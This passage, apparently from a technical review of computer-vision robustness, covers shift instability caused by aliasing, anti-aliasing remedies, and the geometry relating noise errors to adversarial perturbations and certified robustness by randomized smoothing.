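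| AlexNet | 43.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 11.3 |

ResNet-18 changes its answer at 15.6% of the steps in a scale sequence, or nearly five times on average over the sequence's 30 or more steps. VGG-19 is about as stable as ResNet-50 under these four perturbations, although it makes more errors on clean images and has a much worse mCE. Stability under small changes is therefore partly separate from accuracy under heavy corruption.

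How often the answer changes also depends on how the photograph fills the frame. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. The top answer changed for 5% to 14% of images across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. In another test, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The answer changed for 11% to 29% of images. They applied the same kind of shift to every image and did not search for shifts that would change the answer.

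Two public copies of ResNet-50, from different software packages, changed their answers for 6% and 14% of images in the cropping test, so the rate evidently depends on more than the network's design.

### How downsampling causes the instability

When an image shifts, the filter responses in a convolution shift with it. Many networks then average each filter's responses over the whole image, and that average doesn't depend on where the responses are. A network built only from these steps would give the same answer after any shift, apart from effects at the borders.

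Most networks, however, also downsample their responses several times. Max-pooling with a width and stride of 2 takes the larger value of each pair, then moves two places. A convolution with a stride of 2 calculates a response only at every second position. In both cases, a shift of one pixel changes which values the network keeps.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a short example. Max-pooling splits the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) and keeps the larger value in each, so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts left by one place and the first value moves to the end, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The input has the same values in the same cyclic order, but the average output has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

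Max-pooling can be split into two operations, and the second causes the difference. The first takes the maximum at every position of the original signal, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the input only shifts this list. The second operation keeps every other value, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 1 when starting from the first value and 1, 1, 1, 1 when starting from the second.

The sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each cycle of the highest frequency in a signal. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two values, so keeping every second value leaves only one sample per cycle. The result is all ones or all zeros, depending on the starting point, so later layers receive the same values as they would from a uniform area. This effect, in which sampling turns a pattern into a false low-frequency one, is called aliasing.

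Each round of downsampling reduces the set of shifts that are certain to leave the values unchanged. After one halving, only shifts by an even number of pixels qualify, and after two, only multiples of four. InceptionResNetV2 downsamples by a factor of about 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss calculate that only one shift in 60², or 3,600, leaves the output exactly unchanged. They also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. One-pixel shifts changed fewer than 5% of the answers from classifiers trained on early layers, and the share was higher for deeper layers.

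Removing all downsampling solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without downsampling on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. It was perfectly stable under shifts, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of an ordinary version. For larger pictures, this approach requires too much computation. According to Zhang, the second group of layers in a VGG network would need 4 times the original computation, and the fifth would need 256 times.

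### Why training on shifted images is not enough

Standard training includes random crops, so a network processes the same photograph at many positions and could learn smooth filters whose responses are preserved under downsampling. However, Azulay and Weiss argue that training encourages stability only on the training images, and that what the network learns generalizes mainly to similar images.

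ImageNet's pictures are less varied than their number suggests, because photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Almost all the photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. When Azulay and Weiss embedded test photographs at close to the usual size, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of answers. When the embedded photographs were around 100 pixels in size, it altered about 30% of the more modern networks' answers.

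They then measured how typical each test image was by its similarity to its ten nearest training images, using the responses of a late layer in ResNet-50. With ordinary crops, the chance that the answer changed was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical.

Unusual photographs are also harder to classify, and a small disturbance can easily change an uncertain answer. Azulay and Weiss checked this by using one network's confidence to predict the stability of others. Confidence predicted stability, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images did. This favours their explanation, but difficulty may still play a role. They tested their explanation more directly on CIFAR-10 by changing the training. A network trained on shrunken, shifted pictures became more stable mainly on pictures prepared in the same way.

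### Blurring before downsampling

Engineers have long avoided aliasing by blurring a signal before they sample it, which removes frequencies too high for the new grid to represent. Zhang applied this method inside the network. His version of max-pooling takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then discards every second value. With blur weights of ¼, ½, ¼, the two outputs in the example become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now average 0.75.

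Zhang retrained several networks on ImageNet with this change and measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer for two random shifts of the same image. The table gives results for a blur five values wide, with weights in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1.

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Consistency before (%) | Consistency after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 56.58 | 78.18 | 82.51 |
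| VGG-16 | 71.59 | 72.33 | 88.52 | 90.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.74 | 71.38 | 85.11 | 88.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 | 77.04 | 89.20 | 91.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43 | 75.03 | 88.81 | 90.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88 | 72.50 | 86.50 | 87.79 |

The gain in accuracy is unexpected because blurring discards information. Zhang attributes it to the blur acting as a useful constraint on what the network learns. The blur raised ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. On ImageNet-P, the blur reduced ResNet-50's flip probability from 4.9% to 3.8% for shifts and from 11.3% to 9.5% for changes of scale. It also lowered the network's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.4 to 73.4.

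The improvement on ImageNet is still modest, since the blurred ResNet-50 gives different answers for almost 9% of paired shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting a small embedded photograph by one pixel changed the answers of Zhang's networks about 15% of the time. They attribute the remaining instability to the non-linear steps after the blur, because those steps can create new high frequencies.

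Their example starts with a single 1 in a row of zeros and a copy shifted by one place. After the five-value blur and downsampling, the two signals are 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, and both add up to 8. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, they become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 6, 0, 0, so the feature remains in only one of them.

Another remedy keeps the detail sharp and chooses the sampling grid based on the responses. In the pooling example, a rule that always keeps the set of values with the larger total would select 1, 1, 1, 1 both times. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) develops this idea into adaptive polyphase sampling, which gives perfect stability when pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter at the other.

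### Shifts that imitate a moving camera

When a real camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves one side of the frame and a new strip enters at the other, instead of the picture wrapping around. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by resizing 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and shifting a 224-by-224 window by one pixel. The models they tested included OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion images from the web; DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large collection; and AFC, a convolutional network that filters out the high frequencies its non-linear steps create.

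| Model | Same label after a random one-pixel shift (%) | Same label after the worst one-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 |

OpenCLIP is no steadier than ResNet-50, so large training sets don't guarantee stability. AFC is the steadiest of the five models, but its accuracy of 74.9% is well below DINOv2's 84.1%.

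Shifman and Weiss also tested how one-pixel shifts affect image matching with OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They used each model's internal description of a photograph to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. They report that one-pixel shifts significantly alter about 40% of images, meaning that the worst such shift led to a different match. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the label changes, because many pictures in a class are nearly equally similar. The result matters for image search, but it greatly overstates how often a classifier changes its label.

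One remedy needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible window in the picture, and the classifier receives only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same window usually still scores highest, so the classifier gets exactly the same pixels. With one such formula, DINOv2 kept its label after 98.7% of worst-case one-pixel shifts, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Vision transformers

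A vision transformer has no max-pooling, but it still downsamples a picture by cutting it into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, this is equivalent to a convolution with a width and stride of 16. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, and the position codes tie each patch to a fixed place. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes the softmax in standard self-attention as another obstacle to exact stability.

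Michaeli and Soudry worked with XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers and uses a form of attention without this last obstacle. The standard small version gave the same answer after 91.4% of random whole-pixel shifts. They raised this to 99.5% by filtering out high frequencies at each downsampling and non-linear step and removing the position codes. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 82.0% to 81.8%.

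The difference was larger when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly at every shift of up to six pixels in each direction. The standard model's accuracy fell to 70.9%, and the filtered model's only to 81.3%. However, the filtered model took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard model. A model with adaptive polyphase sampling took only 98 hours and was perfectly consistent for whole-pixel shifts, but its consistency was only 94.0% for half-pixel shifts.

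In these tests, pixels pushed off one edge of the picture reappeared at the opposite edge, which can leave an unnatural seam. Michaeli and Soudry therefore also shifted the picture by moving a cropping window, which is closer to what happens when a camera turns. An ordinary vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the models they compared, but with shifts of a fraction of a pixel it did better than the standard XCiT and two other transformers with more built-in spatial structure. This and DINOv2's good result make it hard to say that transformers as a class are less stable than convolutional networks.

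### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Its answer changed from "yes" to "no" when they shifted the picture by two pixels.

In a broader test on 560 images, each image was shifted left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, wrapping around at the edge. GPT-4o's answer changed on 8% of the shifts and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 7%. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of images and Gemini's for 17%. If every shift of every image had the same independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about 49% of images would have been affected. The changes were therefore concentrated in a minority of images.

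Shrinking the picture to 90% of its size changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini's. At least one of two 30-degree rotations changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of images and Gemini's for 16%, though a rotation that large can change the correct answer to questions about direction. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports similar instability in a more recent but small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. On the SEEDBench question set, shifts changed at least one answer for about 16% to 17% of images, and padding or cropping did so for about as many. The paper's headline figure of 37.6% also covers rotations and distracting text placed over the image, so it is a poor measure of the effect of small shifts.

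None of these rates isolates aliasing as the cause, because a vision-language model also has to interpret the question. In the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifts changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer at least once for 31% of SEEDBench questions about counting objects, but for only 14% of questions about the general scene.

Unstable answers were also more often wrong. On another question set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 79% of the time overall and 88% of the time when its answer stayed the same through all the changes to the picture. These stable cases made up 71% of the set, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest. Repeating a question with a slightly altered picture can therefore help identify doubtful answers, although about one in eight stable answers was also wrong.

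## How errors in random noise are related to adversarial perturbations

A classifier's error rate in random noise can be used to estimate the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. An image of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Random noise moves the image in a random direction, while an adversarial perturbation moves it across the boundary by the shortest route. Distances here are straight-line distances between arrays of pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

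### The half-space model

Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat, so that the classifier is right on one side of it and wrong on the other. The wrong side is a half-space. Let d be the margin and u the direction of the shortest route to the boundary, written as n numbers whose squares add up to one. The noise ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points along u moves the picture towards the boundary, and the size of that part is

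u·ε = u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + uₙεₙ

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. Its variance here is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is simply σ². The noisy picture crosses the boundary when u·ε is greater than d, so the error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the margin gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

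With a margin of 0.5, the error rate is 0.003% at σ = 0.125, 2.3% at σ = 0.25, 15.9% at σ = 0.5 and 30.9% at σ = 1. The error rate therefore barely changes until the noise reaches about half the margin, and then it climbs quickly. Levene and Harris fitted a curve with the same flat start and later climb to errors on handwritten digits. Margins vary across photographs, so some pictures fail under slight noise and the average curve bends less sharply than the curve for one picture.

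The model fails in very strong noise. It treats the errors as a half-space, which never contains more than half of the noisy copies, so it can't predict an error rate above 50%. ResNet-50's error under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C averages 71%. A real image has boundaries with many other classes, and strong noise moves it far beyond the region where any of them is roughly flat.

### Why the nearest error is so much closer than the noise

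In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the half-space model to argue that adversarial perturbations are to be expected, given how classifiers perform in noise. In their example, a classifier with a flat boundary misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original image.

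The noisy copies themselves are much further away. Each of the n values adds σ² on average to the squared length of the noise, so a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of σ√n. The number of values n affects this distance but not the margin:

| Image | n | Distance to a typical noisy copy | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values only | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
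| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 in colour | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 224 by 224 in colour | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture lie close to the surface of a sphere with a radius of 5.54. A plane only 0.23 from the centre cuts off 1% of that surface, because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is near its equator, whichever equator is chosen. Random noise is therefore almost always nearly at right angles to the direction that would cause an error.

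The same thing happens in a simple linear score, in which every pixel value has a weight of either +w or −w. Changing each of 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255, always in the harmful direction, shifts the score by 150,528 × w/255, or about 590w. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is √150,528 × w/255, or about 1.5w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls this the clearest explanation of adversarial perturbations: a classifier that relies on many weak features is vulnerable to a small change that moves all of them the wrong way at once.

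An attacker therefore has to search for a direction that crosses the decision boundary, because a random guess will almost certainly fail. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.23 away from a flat boundary, a change of length 0.5 in a random direction has less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of crossing it.

### Random directions and random subspaces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already calculated how far an image must be moved in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes. If d is the distance in the worst-case direction, which is the shortest route to a different answer, and n is the number of values in the image, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√n along that route. The distance in a random direction is therefore roughly √n · d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388.

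They also considered an attacker who can search, but only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The distance then falls to about

√(n/m) · d

If m is 1% of n, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the margin. With a margin of 0.23 and a 224-by-224 picture, that is an average change of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 per value, which a viewer would probably not notice. Perturbations that are mostly random and only slightly adversarial can therefore be very small.

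Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries if the curvature is low enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. When m is 1% of n, the proof requires the ball's radius to be at least about 500 times the margin. For a single random direction in a 224-by-224 picture, it requires a radius at least 750,000 times the margin. The result may also hold for boundaries that curve more sharply than the proof allows.

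To test the result, they searched for the smallest successful perturbation in random subspaces for four networks and divided its length by the predicted √(n/m) · d, so a perfect match would give 1. The averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 even when m was 1% of n. But 1% of an ImageNet picture's dimensions is still about 1,500 directions, so these figures are weaker evidence about noise in a single direction, where the curvature condition is far stricter.

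The attack can also work when the directions aren't random. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, with about one direction for every 228 values in the picture. They still found an invisible combination that changed the network's classification to "pineapple".

### How closely measured networks follow the flat model

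Ford and colleagues checked the half-space formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise strength at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error by following the network's gradients. According to the formula, the distance to the nearest error should be 2.33 times that noise strength. Most of their results, in groups of 50 pictures, were close to this value. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which means training on perturbations that a search has found to cause errors. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula gives.

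The search can miss the nearest error, so each measured distance is an upper limit on the true margin. A calculation based on one wrong class can also miss a much nearer error in another, as happened with one photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, this error rate would put it 0.246 away. A search for a poodle error found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the estimate, but a search for any wrong answer found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

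More recent measurements confirm that the boundary is close, but not that it is flat. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest route to the boundary, then for the shortest route at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance rose smoothly and slowly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes to the picture were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a picture has at most nine boundaries with other classes. If all of them were flat, each step of the search would use up one, and the search would run out of nearby routes after about nine steps.

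The boundary must therefore curve, and Paiton and colleagues measured curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined. The curvature was notably lower in random subspaces than in the subspaces their search had found. This helps explain why treating the boundary as flat can work well for random noise, even though the boundary is not flat in the directions an attacker would use. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, and the training method had a much stronger effect than the network's design or accuracy.

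These results also argue against an older idea that adversarial perturbations lead to tiny, isolated pockets of error. If they did, the boundary would be close in a few directions and far away between them. Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions between the 50 they had found and usually reached the boundary at similar distances, though in a few directions it was much further out.

### What holds without a flat boundary

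The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality replaces the assumption of flatness with a proof. Take the noisy copies of one picture, and let μ, which must be below one half, be the share that the classifier gets wrong. However the errors are arranged, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The median distance reaches this limit only when the errors fill a half-space, and is smaller for any other arrangement with the same error rate. A more general form of the inequality shows that the share of noisy copies within any distance r of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error and at least 95% are within 0.4.

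Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were already close to the maximum, so making noisy pictures much harder to attack would require these networks to have a lower error rate in noise. The required rate can be extremely low. Even with very strong noise of σ = 0.6, it has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the distance can exceed 5.

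The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture at their centre. A classifier that is wrong only on images more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 picture would get about 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, because about 1% lie beyond that distance. The noisy copies would all be close to an error, but the clean picture would be 5.71 away from one. Measurements, not the theorem, show that errors near clean photographs follow the same rule.

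A proof about clean images needs an exact description of where those images lie, which nobody has for photographs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem by inventing a simple data set. Each example is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly

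Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

With n = 500, the distance can be at most 0.10 if the error rate is 1%, and at most 0.23 even if the error rate is one in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues trained a small network that made no errors on 20 million random test points. They still found errors on the inner sphere by searching, at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs with different amounts of data, and all were close to the theoretical limit.

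The result doesn't fully carry over to real images. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical half-space of errors that covered 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from an average digit. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors at an average distance of 1.3. This is only a fifth of the distance possible at such an error rate, so a classifier could be much more robust without being more accurate on clean digits.

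### Turning noise into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the same geometry to build classifiers with a guaranteed margin. Randomized smoothing takes an existing classifier f, runs it on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

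If the most common answer has a probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, all its noisy copies shift by δ too. Of all the classifiers that give the answer on a share p of the original copies, the one that suffers most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

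Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as the length ‖δ‖ is less than R. No real classifier can do worse than this, so the guarantee requires no assumption about f. Cohen and colleagues also derive a larger radius for cases where the second most common answer has a probability q below 1 − p, namely R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "Persian cat". The radius is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If an attacker shifts the picture by 0.3, at least 87% of the noisy copies still get that label, so the smoothed classifier's answer doesn't change. For the smoothed classifier, 2.33σ is a guaranteed minimum distance to the nearest error, whereas the half-space model gave it only as an estimate for a 1% error rate.

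Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per picture and used a cautious lower limit. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture and left a chance of at most 0.1% that the stated radius was too large. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ even if every copy gets the same label. Their base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures, and they certified 500 ImageNet test pictures:

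| Guaranteed radius | Right on clean pictures (%) | Right with the guarantee (%) | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean pictures right, so the guarantee comes with a considerable loss of accuracy. It also covers only small changes. A perturbation of length 0.5 could alter 1,000 of the 150,528 values by four brightness levels each, while noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97. Withstanding very strong random noise therefore protects against only a tiny adversarial change, as the half-space model would suggest.

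### Whether the two kinds of error are one phenomenon

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors in noise and adversarial perturbations are two forms of the same phenomenon. Their evidence came from training as well as geometry. Adversarial training raised accuracy in noise, and training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to adversarial perturbations. They also examined several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks but had only hidden the gradients the attacks relied on. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have easily exposed them.

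An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits is a clear exception. It resists small changes better than an ordinary network, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. When each pixel had a 0.2 probability of turning black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Digits are almost purely black and white, and the network had apparently learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones. Ford and colleagues reply that this network violates the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat. That explains the exception, but it also means the link between the two kinds of error depends on the network and has to be measured for each one.

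A classifier that is robust to noise can also fail on small changes that are not adversarial. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network on pictures with Gaussian noise and tested it on the Gaussian noise corruption from ImageNet-C. At the highest severity, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves but 10% accurate on the published files, which also have light JPEG compression. Averaged over the five severities, noise training improved accuracy by 27 points without compression and by less than 4 points with it. The compression artefacts are hard to see, but they are structured, and the half-space calculation applies only to noise that is independent from one value to the next.

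Adversarial perturbations can also arise because images of different classes lie close together. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proved limits on robustness in two-class problems that hold even for a classifier with no errors on ordinary test images. If an image of one class and an image of the other are 0.8 apart, an attacker who can move each of them by 0.5 can bring both to the same point. Whatever label a classifier gives that point, it is wrong for one of the two. The more of the two classes an attacker can pair up in this way, the higher the lowest possible error under attack. This result matters only where classes come that close together, so it doesn't refute the measurements by Ford and colleagues, but it shows that perfect accuracy would not always remove adversarial perturbations.

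The claim is well supported for Gaussian noise and small perturbations measured by straight-line distance, where the margin largely determines both error rates. It is much weaker for other degradations. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast, and Ford and colleagues describe the relationship as more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

### Degradations that are large in pixel distance

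Part of the difficulty is that pixel distance, like PSNR, ignores how the changes are arranged. Adding 0.1 to every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture, without clipping, moves it by 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. Typical Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves it just as far, but the addition only makes the picture slightly brighter, and brightness is the corruption that ResNet-50 handles best on ImageNet-C. A small shift can also produce a large distance. If a picture has a single vertical edge between the brightness values 10 and 200, moving the edge by one pixel changes 672 values by 0.75 each, a distance of about 19. A guaranteed radius of 0.5, or even 3, covers neither change.

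Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of rose hips. They applied Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, each of which altered at least one pixel value by 240 levels out of 255. All three pictures still show rose hips. A fourth alteration, with the same maximum change in pixel value, turns the picture into a different class. A limit on pixel change that is large enough to include the blur therefore also includes changes that make the original label wrong, so a classifier that never changed its answer within that limit would make mistakes. A smaller limit avoids this but excludes the blur.

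Their alternative takes direction into account. For each picture x, it uses the directions u that lead towards training images of other classes, and scores a change δ as

score = max over u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u)

where g(x, u) is an estimate of how far the picture can move in direction u before its correct label changes. A long change at right angles to all these directions scores zero, and a change that reaches another class scores about 1. On ImageNet, noise, blur and compression got low scores despite their large pixel distances, while changes that altered the correct label got high ones. The method separated the two groups about as well as DreamSim, a network tuned on human judgements of similarity, and it needs no training of its own.

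The score depends on which training images are available to define the directions. It measures how close a change comes to altering the correct label, not whether a particular classifier will get the picture wrong. A blurred photograph can have a low score because it still plainly shows rose hips, but a network may still mislabel it.

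## Which image details classifiers rely on, and which degradations remove them

Whether a degradation causes errors depends on whether it removes details the classifier uses. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect broad shading. Ordinary networks use both, including some detail that people can barely see. Training a network to tolerate damage to fine detail can make it worse at classifying foggy images.

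### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a sum of wave patterns. Each wave is a set of parallel light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. The Fourier transform calculates these waves from the pixel values, and the inverse transform adds them up to restore the image exactly. Describing the waves takes as many numbers as the image has pixels, which is 1,024 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A colour image has a separate set of waves for each channel. The closer the stripes, the higher the wave's spatial frequency. Photographs have most of their energy (the sum of the squared wave strengths) at low frequencies.

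Because Gaussian noise is spread evenly across frequencies, it can drown out the weak fine detail while the broad shading stays clear. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels leaves a wave of f cycles per pixel with this share of its strength:

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

After a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels, a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 93% of its strength, one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%.

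Low contrast weakens every wave by the same factor. If α is the image's share of a mix with uniform grey g, the change to the picture is

x′ − x = (1 − α)(g − x)

Reducing an image's contrast produces a change with the same mix of frequencies as the image itself, apart from its average brightness, so most of the change is at low frequencies. Fog also reduces contrast, and it adds a pale layer that varies smoothly across the scene.

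Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, classify corruptions by the share of this change that lies at high frequencies:

‖H(x′ − x)‖² / ‖x′ − x‖²

where H is a filter that removes the low frequencies. Noise has a high share, and so do many kinds of blur, while fog and low contrast have a low one. The labels describe where most of the change is, not which details suffer most. A "low-frequency" loss of contrast weakens fine detail in the same proportion as broad shading.

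### How noise and blur pass through a network

Dodge and Karam compared how VGG-16's filters responded to a clean, a blurred and a noisy photograph of a Persian cat. The network labelled the blurred photograph "toy poodle" and the noisy one "chow-chow".

Noise strongly disturbed the first layer because many filters there responded to its rapid changes in brightness. For example, a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels outputs zero on a uniform wall, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 25 makes its output vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 35. In the last convolutional layer, the responses no longer looked noisy, but they were very different from the responses to the clean picture.

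Blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly but the last layer's a great deal. Dodge and Karam concluded that small early changes grow as they pass through the network. This may be because later filters sum many early responses. Random changes partly cancel out in the sum, but blur weakens all the edge responses together, so its effects add up.

Dodge and Karam inspected these responses by eye and show only one photograph. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured the effect in a ResNet-18. They divided the change in each filter's output by the change in the picture:

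D = ‖z − z′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where z and z′ are the filter's responses to the clean and corrupted pictures. They counted a response as stable if D was below a threshold. The share of stable responses fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones, under both Gaussian noise and fog.

A stable filter isn't necessarily useful, so Yang and colleagues switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the first-stage filters, then trained a new final layer on clean pictures. Corruption reduced the network's accuracy less when it kept the stable half. This suggests that early disturbances contribute to later errors, although a network that is less accurate on clean pictures also has less accuracy to lose.

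Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, intervened during training instead. They added a penalty for differences between neighbouring responses in the first layer:

penalty = Σ |z(i, j+1) − z(i, j)| + |z(i+1, j) − z(i, j)|

This discourages the scattered filter responses that noise causes. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The corrupted error here is a plain average, not divided by AlexNet's error.

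| Training | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 49.9 |
| AugMix | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix with the penalty | 14.8 | 35.9 |

The penalty reduced errors on all the high-frequency corruptions but increased them on clean pictures and on low-frequency corruptions such as fog and low contrast. It worked best in the early layers, which fits Dodge and Karam's finding that noise greatly disturbs those layers.

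### Useful detail that people can hardly see

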